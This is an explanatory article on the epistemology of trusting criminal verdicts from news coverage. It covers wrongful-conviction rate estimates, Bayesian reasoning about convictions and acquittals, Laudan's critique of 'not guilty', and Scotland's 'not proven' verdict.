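# Trusting trial verdicts from news reports: when a belief about guilt is justified

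## What a verdict says and what the public has to go on

A verdict is a court's formal decision on whether a defendant committed the crime in the charge. Courts in most countries sit in public and journalists report many of their trials, so people far from the courtroom form opinions about defendants they have never seen. Most of them know the verdict and what they have read in a few news reports, or perhaps seen in a later documentary. Suppose a jury convicts a builder of setting fire to a client's warehouse. Someone who has read three articles about the trial hears a colleague ask, "Did he do it?" They could answer "yes", "no", "probably" or "I can't tell". Philosophers of law and epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask which of these answers the verdict and the articles support.

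### Who decides a trial, and what they explain

Who decides guilt depends on the country. In *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights compared the criminal courts of the Council of Europe's member states and found three arrangements. In fourteen states, including the Netherlands and Turkey, professional judges decided alone. Twenty-four, including Germany, France and Italy, used mixed panels, on which lay people and professional judges deliberate together about guilt and sentence. Ten had the traditional jury, which decides guilt without a judge taking part. These included Ireland, Spain, the United Kingdom and, for serious appeals, Norway. Governments still argue over the choice. The British government had planned to have judges hear more trials without a jury in the Crown Court, which tries serious cases in England and Wales, but it gave up most of that plan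 in October 2026. Under the changes in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), only technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases would go to a judge alone.

Whether judges or a jury decide a case matters to outsiders because professional judges usually write down their reasons and traditional juries usually do not. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights found only two exceptions among the jury systems it compared, Spain and the Swiss canton of Geneva. A Spanish jury lists the facts it considers proved and not proved, and briefly names the evidence behind its verdict. Belgium has required its jury courts to state their main reasons since January 2010. Jong Goo Kim's comparison of European jury systems reports that France now requires reasons too. Austria still exempts its juries, and its Constitutional Court approved the exemption in 2017.

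The Taxquet case in Belgium shows how little an outsider can learn from a verdict given without reasons. In 2003 a court in Liège began trying Richard Taxquet and seven others over the murder of a prominent politician. The presiding judge put thirty-two questions to the jury, four of them about Taxquet, who denied any involvement. The main question asked whether he was guilty of the killing in any of several ways. He could have carried it out, given help without which it could not have happened, incited it through gifts, promises or threats, or incited it through speeches or printed matter. The jury answered yes, and the court sentenced him to twenty years. A newspaper reader could not have told from that answer which of these things the jurors thought he had done, or what had persuaded them. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that Belgium had breached his right to a fair trial,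 but it did not decide whether he took part in the murder. The court accepted that juries may decide without giving reasons, but added that "the accused, and indeed the public, must be able to understand the verdict", as the Law Gazette reported at the time.

In England, the nearest thing to an explanation of a verdict is the judge's summing-up of the evidence before the jury retires. It sets out reasons that could justify a conviction or an acquittal. Ward (2016) points out in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* that the public will usually never learn what moved an English jury. Someone who reads the summing-up knows a good deal more than most newspaper readers about what the jurors might have thought, but would still have to guess at their actual reasons.

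### Legal guilt and factual guilt

Every court needs a standard of proof, a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to find against someone. In criminal trials in the English-speaking world, and in slightly different words in many other places, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The philosopher Lewis Ross stresses in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024) that this makes the two verdicts lopsided. "Guilty" means that the jury found the evidence met the standard, while "not guilty" means only that it did not. A juror who thinks there is a good chance that the builder lit the fire, but still has a reasonable doubt, must vote to acquit.

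Civil courts, which handle disputes such as claims for compensation, normally require less proof than criminal courts. The claim only has to be more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. A criminal court can therefore acquit someone of sexual assault and a civil court can order the same person to pay compensation for it, without either court making a mistake. Ross explains the difference in standards by the harm done by wrong verdicts. Making it harder to convict means that fewer innocent people are punished but more guilty people are released.

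In Anglo-American law, a guilty verdict usually requires proof of both an act and a state of mind. If the builder caused the fire by accidentally leaving a blowlamp burning, he is not guilty of a charge that requires intent. Press coverage often focuses on the act because it makes a better story, but in many trials nobody disputes the act.

Factual guilt means that the defendant did what the charge says, including having any state of mind the charge requires. Legal guilt means that a court has convicted the defendant and the conviction stands. A person can be guilty in either sense without being guilty in the other, and only legal guilt can end. An English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021)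 describes the faulty statistics in that evidence and records that an appeal court later reversed the conviction. The reversal ended Clark's legal guilt without changing the facts of how the boys died.

Some lawyers have little use for the distinction between factual and legal guilt. In a passage that appears in Equality by Lot's *Thomas and Pollack* (2022), the American legal writers Thomas and Pollack discuss a narrow conception on which guilt is whatever the courts finally hold. They grant that this is practical, since a prison governor needs to know only whether a conviction stands. But they object that, on this conception, it makes no sense to ask whether a verdict was correct once the highest court has affirmed the conviction. People do ask, and courts that reopen old convictions on new evidence plainly think the question can have an answer. The colleague who asks about the builder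 is asking about factual guilt, since everyone who read the verdict already knows about legal guilt.

### Credence, belief and knowledge

A person can take several attitudes to the builder's factual guilt. Credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. A reader who would be as surprised to learn that the builder is innocent as to draw the one black ball from a bag of ten has a credence of 0.9 in his guilt. Outright belief is taking something to be true. A reader with this attitude might stop wondering whether the builder did it, call him "the man who burned down that warehouse" and refuse to hire him. The two attitudes need not go together, since someone can have a high credence in the builder's guilt and still decline to say flatly that he did it.

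A belief is justified if the holder's evidence properly supports it, whether or not it turns out true. Suppose the jury relied on a laboratory report of petrol on the builder's clothes, every newspaper described the report accurately, and nobody had reason to suspect that a technician had mixed up the samples. A reader may have been justified in believing the builder guilty even if he is innocent. Knowledge also requires the belief to be true and, according to most philosophers, not true by luck. If the builder did light the fire, but people thought so only because of the mixed-up samples, the reader's belief is justified and true, but on the usual view the reader still does not know that the builder did it.

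### Learning from what others say

In philosophy, testimony covers anything a person learns from being told it, in speech or in writing, including a witness's account, a newspaper report or a verdict. Philosophers disagree about when testimony justifies belief. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls reductionism, a hearer needs independent reasons to think the source reliable. Its defenders worry that without this requirement, a reader could justifiably believe a random blogger merely for lack of any reason to doubt the post. On the rival view, non-reductionism, hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have reason for doubt. Its defenders can point to a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel, or to small children, who believe their parents long before they could check whether parents are reliable. The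 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) adds the case of a passenger who trusts a gate announcement at an airport without having looked into the announcer's record.

On both views, a reader has good independent reasons to trust a report that the jury convicted the builder, because many outlets carry the same fact and an error would soon come out. It is harder, on both views, to justify the further conclusion that he did it. A reductionist needs to know how reliable juries are. A non-reductionist can start by trusting the jury but must reconsider on learning of a reason for doubt, such as a group of scientists publicly rejecting the laboratory report.

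It also matters how close the reader is to the facts. Primary evidence consists of the exhibits, the witness evidence, the transcripts and any reasoned judgments in a case. A secondhand account is a report, film or website that selects from this material and describes it. The person with three articles has only secondhand accounts, each shaped by a reporter, and usually an editor, who decided what to leave out. Ward, discussing expert witnesses, draws on a distinction between the evidence for a claim and a particular person's evidence for it. "Many experts say so" is a poor answer to the question of what the evidence is that smoking causes lung cancer, but a secondhand report that the researchers agree is a perfectly good answer if someone asks what *my* evidence is. In the same way, the evidence against the builder is the petrol on his clothes, while the reader's evidence is that some journalists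 described petrol and that a jury, having heard the rest, convicted. This is real evidence, but its strength can differ from that of the evidence the jury heard.

### How much a piece of evidence should change a credence

Probability theory has a rule for how far new evidence should move a credence. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

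new odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before the new evidence is considered. They often start from a base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. When the question is guilt, it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is guilty than if they are innocent.

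*Legal Probabilism* has an example with blood at a crime scene. Suppose that the other evidence gives a defendant a 1% chance of being the source of the blood, so that the prior odds are 1 to 99. The defendant's blood matches. The real source would be certain to match, and an unconnected person would match 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The arithmetic takes one line:

20 × 1/99 = 20/99, or a probability of about 0.17

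Many people who hear that only 5% of innocent people would match conclude that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source. They confuse the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match, a mistake statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy.

The Clark case shows why both parts of the rule matter. The paediatrician reached 1 in 73 million by multiplying 1 in 8,543 by itself, which assumes that two infant deaths in one family are independent. But shared genes or surroundings could make a second death more likely after a first. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that the mother was innocent. Two deaths are equally certain whether she killed both boys or both died naturally, so the deaths alone have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change the odds. Judging her guilt required comparing the probabilities of two rare events, double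 murder and double natural death, and then weighing the other evidence. Remembering only the 1 in 73 million gave a newspaper reader little help with that judgment.

A guilty verdict can go into the same formula. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that the court would convict this defendant if guilty, divided by the probability that it would convict if the defendant were innocent. No news report contains either number, so a reader has to rely on research into how often juries err. The reader also needs prior odds, and people start from different assumptions. In YouGov's *If you see that a person is on trial for a crime* (2025), a poll of 4,821 adults in Great Britain, 20% said they tend to assume guilt when they learn that a person is on trial, 4% said they assume innocence, and 67% said they make no assumption. Making no assumption is a reasonable way to avoid an outright belief, but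 it doesn't supply prior odds, because treating guilt and innocence as equally likely is also an assumption.

### The citizen's question

Philosophers have written much more about jurors than about people who follow trials in the news. Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, describes an "explosion" of recent work applying epistemology to the law of evidence. One long-running dispute is whether jurors must know that a defendant is guilty to convict properly. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Norms of criminal conviction* (2021) that they need not. She holds that a juror can properly vote to convict without believing the defendant is guilty, and even when the defendant is innocent. If she is right, readers who take a guilty verdict to mean that the jurors believe the defendant did it may be reading too much into it.

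Other philosophers think the whole field went wrong at the start by applying rules for individual thinkers to courts, and Ross tries to answer them in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*. The reverse worry applies to the public, since it is far from obvious that rules made for courts should govern what a private person thinks. Ross addressed the public's side in a 2026 paper on the intellectual and moral conditions for doubting a conviction. He calls the issue "neglected" in his abstract, which appears in LSE's *When can citizens doubt criminal convictions?* (2026).

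The person with three articles and a curious colleague faces three questions. How far should someone who knows little else trust the verdict? What would that person gain by reading more coverage, or the evidence itself? And does the presumption of innocence, which requires a court to treat defendants as innocent until the prosecution has proved its case, place any obligation on people who will never sit on the jury?

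## How often guilty verdicts are right

Courts do not knowingly convict innocent people, so wrongful convictions look just like correct ones when they happen. The share of convictions that are correct depends on what share of defendants are guilty and how often juries convict guilty and innocent defendants. In an invented example, 100 people stand trial and 70 of them are factually guilty. If juries convict 85% of the guilty defendants and 10% of the innocent ones, they convict 59.5 guilty people and 3 innocent people, so about 95% of the 62.5 convictions are correct.

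The odds formula gives the same result. The prior odds of guilt are 7 to 3. Juries convict a guilty defendant 8.5 times as often as an innocent one, so the likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict is 8.5:

8.5 × 7/3 = 59.5/3, or about 20 to 1

The likelihood ratio depends on the juries, while the prior odds depend on whom police and prosecutors bring to trial. In the next table, the juries stay the same and only the share of guilty defendants changes.

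| Guilty people among 100 defendants | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 76.5 | 1 | 99% |
| 70 | 59.5 | 3 | 95% |
| 50 | 42.5 | 5 | 89% |
| 30 | 25.5 | 7 | 78% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 9 | 49% |

If the police charged people so carelessly that only 10 defendants in 100 were guilty, these same juries would convict more innocent people than guilty ones. If half the defendants were innocent, juries could convict only about 4% of the innocent, instead of 10%, for 95% of guilty verdicts to be right again. So much of the trust people place in juries is trust that investigators and prosecutors drop weak cases. There is some sign that they do. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) reports that American trial judges rated the evidence for conviction as weak in fewer than one in ten of the trials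 they heard. But this screening works only if the evidence points the right way, and a false confession can persuade a prosecutor as easily as a jury.

### Counting the mistakes

Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. That figure is the number of known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, divided by the number of all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion. It therefore counts every undiscovered wrongful conviction as correct. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call the claim "silly" and look instead for a group of cases in which people have searched hard for mistakes.

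Gross and colleagues chose to study American death sentences. Nearly all prisoners on death row have lawyers, and courts review almost all their cases repeatedly. Death sentences make up less than a tenth of 1% of American prison sentences, yet they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Gross and colleagues define an exoneration as an official decision that a convicted person is no longer legally responsible for the crime. Courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004.

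That share is too low to serve as an error rate, for two reasons. Some prisoners had spent only a year or two on death row when the study ended, while exonerations took about ten years on average. Courts had also moved more than a third of the prisoners to ordinary prison sentences, and people no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate for those still under threat. Gross and colleagues attribute this to lawyers and judges giving those cases much less attention. To correct for both problems, they used survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to estimate how many patients would die by a given year if a study could follow all of them for that long. Here exoneration takes the place of death, and the analysis stops following prisoners once they leave death row. They estimated that 4.1% would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat of execution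 for 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

The method assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay, which is doubtful because judges and governors sometimes reduce a sentence when they are unsure of the prisoner's guilt. When the researchers assumed instead that executed prisoners would never have won exoneration, and that resentenced prisoners had twice the average chance of it, the estimate rose to 4.4%. Some exonerated people may be guilty, and if a tenth of them were, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that all 216 prisoners who had been on death row for more than 21.4 years are guilty. Gross and colleagues therefore regard 4.1% as a cautious estimate.

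DNA gives a more direct check when the crime left biological traces. *Innocents Convicted* (Risinger, 2007) examined death sentences between 1982 and 1989 for murders that involved rape. Risinger estimated the total number of these sentences from a sample of 406 cases, assumed that about two-thirds would yield usable DNA, and compared the known DNA exonerations with that two-thirds. This gave a minimum error rate of 3.3% and a likely maximum of around 5%. The estimate's weakness, as Gross and colleagues note, is that it relies on only 11 exonerations. Three more or three fewer would have moved the minimum by almost a percentage point.

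Both of these estimates start from exonerations, which happen only if somebody reopens a case. In Virginia, researchers could test DNA from old convictions whether or not anyone had claimed to be innocent, because the forensic scientist Mary Jane Burton and the people she trained had attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files. These survived when the state destroyed almost all its other forensic evidence from the period. *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012) reported on 715 convictions for murder or sexual assault between 1973 and 1987 and put the share of wrongful ones at either 5% or 8%.

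Five years later, some of the same researchers went through the surviving court files and estimated a higher rate of wrongful conviction. Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) report in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction* that 231 of the 430 convictions involving sexual assault gave a clear DNA result. In 12.6% of those 231, the test excluded the convicted person and, given the rest of the file, supported a claim of wrongful conviction. Adjusting for the cases without a clear result lowered the figure to 11.6%.

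A DNA result that supports a claim of wrongful conviction doesn't always prove it. A rapist may leave no semen, and the DNA on a swab may come from someone the victim had seen earlier, so the researchers had to judge what each exclusion meant from case files, some of which were incomplete or missing. They also added five earlier exonerations that had led Virginia to begin the testing. If all five are among the 231 cases, leaving them out would lower the 12.6% figure to about 10.6%. All these convictions predate DNA testing, which today would clear many wrongly suspected men before trial.

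*Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners* (Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway, 2018) reports an anonymous survey that asked people entering one state's prisons whether they had been involved in the crimes for which courts had most recently convicted them. They very often said that they had. The researchers checked what they could against official records and estimated that 6% of the convictions were wrongful, with large differences between offences. They estimated that prisoners made false or implausible claims of innocence in 2% of cases. The survey covers ordinary crimes, which the death-row and DNA studies miss. But prisoners can lie about things that no record shows, and some may misjudge whether what they did meets the legal definition of the crime. The survey also left out everyone whose conviction didn't lead to prison.

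The National Registry of Exonerations, which three American universities run, collects known cases. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* gives its total since 1989 as 3,797. The Registry's latest annual report, from which The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026) reprints long passages, lists 97 exonerations in 2025, the lowest number in any of its annual reports since the one for 2013. This low number is weak evidence of whether trials improved, because the Registry is still finding cases from 2025 and its totals jump when a single scandal leads to many exonerations at once. In 2022, one Illinois county had 99 drug exonerations in a run of cases in which police officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. The Registry cannot count innocent people who have not been cleared.

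None of these numbers is an error rate for crime in general. About 95% of American felony convictions follow guilty pleas, at which nobody presents evidence, and hardly anyone re-examines them afterwards. Gross and colleagues suspect that murder convictions are wrong more often than others, because police and prosecutors pursue cases with weak evidence when somebody has died, but they have no data to test this. DNA helps identify wrongful convictions mainly in sexual assault cases. Summaries of the research also disagree. George Thomas, in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?*, places most published estimates between 0.5% and 2%, while Walsh and colleagues say the most widely accepted ones run from 1% to 5%.

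### From agreement to accuracy

Researchers also study accuracy by comparing two verdicts on the same trial. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had 555 judges report on 3,576 jury trials of the 1950s and say how they would have decided without a jury. The judge and the jury agreed in 78% of the trials. Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the study with about 300 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington and Maricopa County, Arizona, and found agreement in 75%. When the two disagreed, the judge was usually harsher. In 19% of the newer trials the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted, and in 6% the jury convicted a defendant whom the judge would have acquitted.

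The 6% matters more to someone who already knows that the jury convicted. Excluding hung juries, the judges would also have convicted in about 92% of the cases in which the newer juries did, compared with about 97% in the 1950s data.

But a judge and a jury can agree and both be wrong. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, shows how to get from agreement to accuracy. Suppose the judge and the jury each reach the correct verdict with probability *p*, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree if both are right, which has probability *p* × *p*, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). So:

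agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Without the deadlocked juries, agreement in the newer trials was 77%. Putting 0.77 on the left and solving for *p* gives about 0.87 (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). The equation also has a solution at about 0.13, since a judge and a jury who were each wrong about 87% of the time would agree just as often, but Spencer takes the higher value.

The two assumptions probably make juries look more accurate than they are. Spencer thinks judges are likely to be somewhat more accurate than juries, and if judges were right 10 percentage points more often, the jury's figure would drop to 82%. Judges and juries also hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can fool both, and their agreement then raises the accuracy estimate even though both are wrong. Spencer therefore treats 87% as an upper limit, and 89% as the upper limit for the 1950s trials. These figures also cover acquittals,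 so they aren't the chance that a convicted person is guilty.

To separate the two kinds of mistake, Spencer built a second model that also used the judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence. It treats the true answer in each trial as an unknown and finds the error rates that best fit the pattern of verdicts and ratings. On this model 28% of the defendants were not guilty. Juries convicted 25% of those defendants and acquitted 14% of the guilty ones. About 10% of the convictions were wrong, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. In the odds formula, the likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict is 0.86 ÷ 0.25, or 3.44, much lower than in the invented example:

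3.44 × 72/28 ≈ 8.8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.9

By this estimate, 72% of all the defendants were guilty, compared with 90% of those the juries convicted. The judges would not have protected the innocent better than the juries did. Under the model, they would have convicted 37% of the innocent defendants, though the standard error is large, at 9 points.

These numbers need a good deal of caution. They rest on 271 trials in four places, two of which the original researchers picked because of worries about deadlocked juries. The model may also count a defendant who committed the crime as innocent if the judge and jury both acquit because the evidence is thin. Spencer sees the estimates only as a reason for further studies.

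### Which group of past cases?

These figures are hard to apply to the builder convicted of burning down a client's warehouse. Nobody has measured how often arson convictions are wrong. The builder also belongs to many groups, such as people convicted of any crime, people convicted by juries, people convicted in his country and people convicted based on one laboratory report. Each group may have a different error rate, and nothing about the case shows which rate to use. This is called the reference class problem.

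In the newer study, judges and juries agreed in 89% of trials in Maricopa County but only 64% in Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that the two courts may receive different mixes of cases, so this doesn't show that Washington's juries were worse. Agreement also varied with the strength of the evidence. In a subset of the 1950s trials that Spencer describes, judge and jury agreed in 91% of the 675 cases that the judge thought clear, but in only 59% of the 516 that the judge thought close. Someone who learns that a case was close therefore has good reason to trust the conviction less than an average one.

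A narrow group resembles the case more closely, but it contains fewer cases, and usually nobody has counted the errors in it. The narrowest group contains only the builder. A sensible compromise is to start from the narrowest group with decent data and adjust for known differences, though this doesn't give a precise number. For the builder, that means starting from the studies of serious American crimes, then taking into account that nobody died in the fire, so prosecutors may have been under less pressure to go ahead with weak evidence. Famous trials raise a further difficulty because journalists don't choose them at random. Many are murder trials, the group in which Gross and colleagues suspect that mistakes are more common.

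### Evidence that has misled courts

Readers often know at least what kind of evidence the prosecution used, and exoneration records list the kinds that have contributed to wrongful convictions. The American figures in the table are for 2024 and come mostly from MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025). The European figures cover 144 cases and come from *European exonerations*. A wrongful conviction can have several causes.

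| Contributing factor | American exonerations, 2024 | European exonerations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identification by a witness | 26% | 24% |
| False confession | 15% | 35% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | 25% |
| False accusation or perjury | 72% | 33% |

In 2025 the American share for forensic evidence rose to 40%. These shares measure how often each kind of evidence turns up among known wrongful convictions, so they do not show that 15% of confessions are false. To know how often convictions that rest on a confession are wrong, one would also need to know how many correct convictions involve one. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 convictions are wrong, and 15% of the wrong ones and half of the correct ones involve a confession. Then fewer than 2% of the convictions with a confession are wrong. If an eyewitness identification features in 26% of the wrong convictions and only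 10% of the correct ones, about 12% of the convictions with an identification are wrong. The half and the 10% are invented, but they show why a kind of evidence with a smaller share in the table could be either more or less reliable than one with a larger share.

*Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (2013) comes closer to a proper comparison by setting wrongful convictions beside "near misses", in which an innocent suspect was charged but not convicted. False confessions and official error were about equally common in both groups. The paper concludes that these factors probably make an innocent person more likely to be charged, but not more likely to be convicted once charged. For the 100 defendants, this means false confessions put more innocent people on trial but leave the jury's error rate about the same.

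Confessions deserve particular care in murder cases. According to *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent*, 12% of all exonerations the Registry had listed by January 2019 involved a false confession, but 23% of homicide exonerations did. In one case, six men were convicted over a killing in Chicago in 1987. In the Registry's account, which Levy (2026) reprints in *April 29; National Registry*, detectives used violence to obtain false confessions and forced witnesses to make false identifications. DNA testing later excluded all six men as the source of a profile on the murder weapons, and they were exonerated in 2025. A newspaper reader in the 1980s might have thought the confessions and identifications confirmed each other, although the same detectives had produced both.

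A second guilty verdict adds little evidence of guilt if both juries relied on the same faulty forensic analysis. Two Pennsylvania juries convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murdering a friend, the first in 1983 and the second in 1988. His lawyers later found mistakes in the state expert's analysis of the bullet wounds, as well as material that undermined a key witness. He was exonerated in October 2025 after more than forty years in prison.

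Of the 97 American exonerations in 2025, 31 were cases in which no crime had occurred. Even a guilty plea can be a poor guide to what happened. Patience Frazier, one of those 31 people, had pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada after prosecutors accused her of ending her pregnancy with drugs. A judge set the conviction aside in 2021, after hearing that nobody could say whether there had been signs of life after the birth, and the court dismissed the case in 2025.

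### What "convicted" supports by itself

Someone who knows only that a court convicted a defendant of a serious crime has good reason to think the defendant probably did it. Most direct estimates put the share of wrong convictions between 3% and 12%, which implies a credence in factual guilt of roughly 0.88 to 0.97. A credence a little above 0.9 is a reasonable place to start. The range comes from serious American crimes, many of them decades old, so readers elsewhere should be less confident in it. There is very little evidence about minor crimes and guilty pleas.

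It is reasonable to conclude from a jury's guilty verdict that the defendant probably did it, but none of these studies justifies concluding that there is no real chance he is innocent. If they are roughly right, a person who read about a hundred such convictions and accepted them all would be wrong about somewhere between three and twelve people, and couldn't tell which ones from the verdicts alone.

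## What an acquittal shows, and how later courts use earlier verdicts

Suppose the jury had acquitted the builder instead. That verdict would not show how likely it is that he lit the fire. In the example of 100 defendants, 70 are guilty, and juries acquit 15% of the guilty and 90% of the innocent. They therefore acquit 10.5 guilty and 27 innocent people, so about 28% of those acquitted are guilty.

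The odds formula gives the same result. A guilty defendant is only a sixth as likely to win an acquittal as an innocent one (0.15 ÷ 0.9):

1/6 × 7/3 = 7/18, or a probability of 0.28

An acquittal is therefore good evidence of innocence, since it lowers the probability of guilt from 0.7 to 0.28. But 0.28 is still far higher than the probability for a random adult, which is 0.000002 in a city of 500,000 adults, one of whom lit the fire. The police had some reason to suspect the builder, such as the petrol on his clothes, and the jury's doubts do not remove that reason.

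As with convictions, the answer depends on whom prosecutors bring to trial.

| Guilty people among 100 defendants | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people acquitted | Share of the acquitted who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13.5 | 9 | 60% |
| 70 | 10.5 | 27 | 28% |
| 50 | 7.5 | 45 | 14% |
| 30 | 4.5 | 63 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 81 | 2% |

Readers who trust convictions because prosecutors rarely charge the wrong person should trust acquittals less for the same reason. If 90 of every 100 defendants are guilty, 99% of convictions are correct, but most acquitted defendants are guilty too. Spencer estimates from real American trials that about 32% of acquitted defendants were guilty. The true share could be higher, because Spencer's model may classify some guilty defendants as innocent.

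### Laudan's case against "not guilty"

These averages cover very different cases. One defendant may have hotel records that place him abroad on the night of the crime, while another goes free because a key witness seemed unsure. The court finds both "not guilty". The philosopher Larry Laudan argues in *Need verdicts come in pairs?* (2010) that this fails the public. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means roughly 95% confidence, he argues, an acquittal fits every level of confidence below that, from proven innocence to very probable guilt. He compares the courts to a shop assistant who has measured a chair but will tell the customer only that it fits through his study door. Innocent defendants go home under suspicion, and employers and neighbours don't learn which defendants the jurors thought very probably guilty.

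Laudan sketches a system with four verdicts, as a thought experiment and not as a recommendation:

| Verdict | What it requires | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | The prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Possible prison sentence |
| Probably guilty | The prosecution shows that guilt is more likely than not | No prison, but probation and a possible retrial on new evidence |
| Probably innocent | Neither side meets its burden | No record of the arrest or trial |
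| Innocent | The defendant chooses to seek this verdict and gives clear and convincing evidence, which Laudan puts at about 75% confidence | No record, and the state pays the defence costs |

The obvious objection is that the state would be penalising people without proving their guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Laudan replies that the presumption of innocence allows any standard of proof above 50%. Even someone who rejects the penalties could accept the verdicts as information, but the verdicts would still give only the jurors' opinion, based on the evidence the judge had allowed them to hear.

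Laudan goes further in the blog post *'Not Guilty'*, writing that a verdict of "not guilty" gives no grounds at all for inferring that the defendant probably did not do it. That is right about the meaning of the words, but the evidential value of a verdict also depends on how often juries reach it when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. In every row of the table except the top one, an acquitted person probably did not do it. Laudan would be right about real trials only if nearly all defendants were guilty or juries acquitted guilty people much more often than in the example.

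### How many of the acquitted are guilty?

Laudan defends a similar claim in his 2016 book *The Law's Flaws*, estimating that 75% to 80% of the people American juries acquitted of violent crimes in 2008 were guilty. The legal philosopher Diego Dei Vecchi disputes the estimate in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*.

Laudan assumes that prosecutors would not go to trial without a strong case. In Scotland, juries could until recently choose between two kinds of acquittal, "not guilty" and "not proven". In the mid-2000s, 71% of the people acquitted of homicide there received "not proven", which Laudan takes to mean that the jurors thought them probably guilty. His other evidence is Kalven and Zeisel's survey of judges in the 1950s, who considered only 5% of trials clear cases for acquittal. At that rate, the roughly 45,000 American trials for violent crime in 2008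 would have produced 2,250 clear acquittals, but juries acquitted about 15,000 people. Laudan concludes that the other 85% of acquittals were close cases in which the defendant was probably guilty, and he settles on 75%, between the Scottish and American figures.

Dei Vecchi objects that nobody had defined "not proven", so jurors may have chosen it for many reasons. He also objects that Laudan gives no argument for applying Scottish figures, or American ones from half a century earlier, to the United States in 2008. He finds Laudan inconsistent as well, because Laudan had long complained that "beyond reasonable doubt" measures how sure jurors feel and not how strong the evidence is, yet his estimate treats the confidence of judges and jurors as a measure of the evidence. Dei Vecchi argues that one would have to examine the evidence against acquitted defendants to show that most of them were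 guilty.

Treating "probably guilty" as "guilty" is also a mistake. Suppose jurors rightly considered 75 of 100 acquitted defendants 70% likely to be guilty. About 53 of those 75 would be guilty, not all of them, though a few of the other 25 might be too. But Dei Vecchi goes too far when he denies that such probabilities could show anything about the number of mistaken acquittals. If jurors' confidence matched the evidence, it would support an estimate like this one, even though nobody could say which acquittals were mistaken. His better point is that nobody has shown that jurors' confidence does match the evidence.

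Laudan's figure is also hard to reconcile with other research. If 75% of the 15,000 acquitted people were guilty, and nearly all the convicted were too, then about nine in ten defendants were guilty and juries acquitted more than a quarter of the guilty. Spencer estimated that 72% of defendants were guilty and that juries acquitted 14% of the guilty. In the blog post, Laudan uses newer Scottish figures, in which "not proven" made up 27% of murder acquittals and 35% of rape acquittals, and concludes that between a quarter and a third of Scottish acquittals are false. Because his method gives such different answers for different years, it is a poor measure of how many guilty people go free.

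### Scotland's third verdict

Scotland's "not proven" verdict came about by accident. According to *Beyond Doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022), Scottish juries in the seventeenth century stated only whether particular facts were "proven" or "not proven", and the judge decided guilt. A jury won back the right to say "not guilty" in 1728, but "not proven" remained as another way to acquit. Juries used it in up to three-quarters of acquittals in the late nineteenth century and in 30.5% of acquittals between 2015 and 2020. The two verdicts had the same legal effect, and judges did not explain the difference.

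Victorian lawyers disagreed about what the Scottish verdict "not proven" meant. A. V. Dicey thought that "not guilty" in Scotland meant the jury was convinced of the defendant's innocence, and that "not proven" covered everything between that and guilt, so a jury could return it while completely uncertain. William Forsyth thought that "not guilty" meant what it does in England, that the evidence fell short. "Not proven" could then only single out defendants whom the jury particularly suspected, and Forsyth thought it unfair to leave that suspicion on their record. A "not proven" verdict would therefore justify more confidence in guilt if jurors followed Forsyth than if they followed Dicey.

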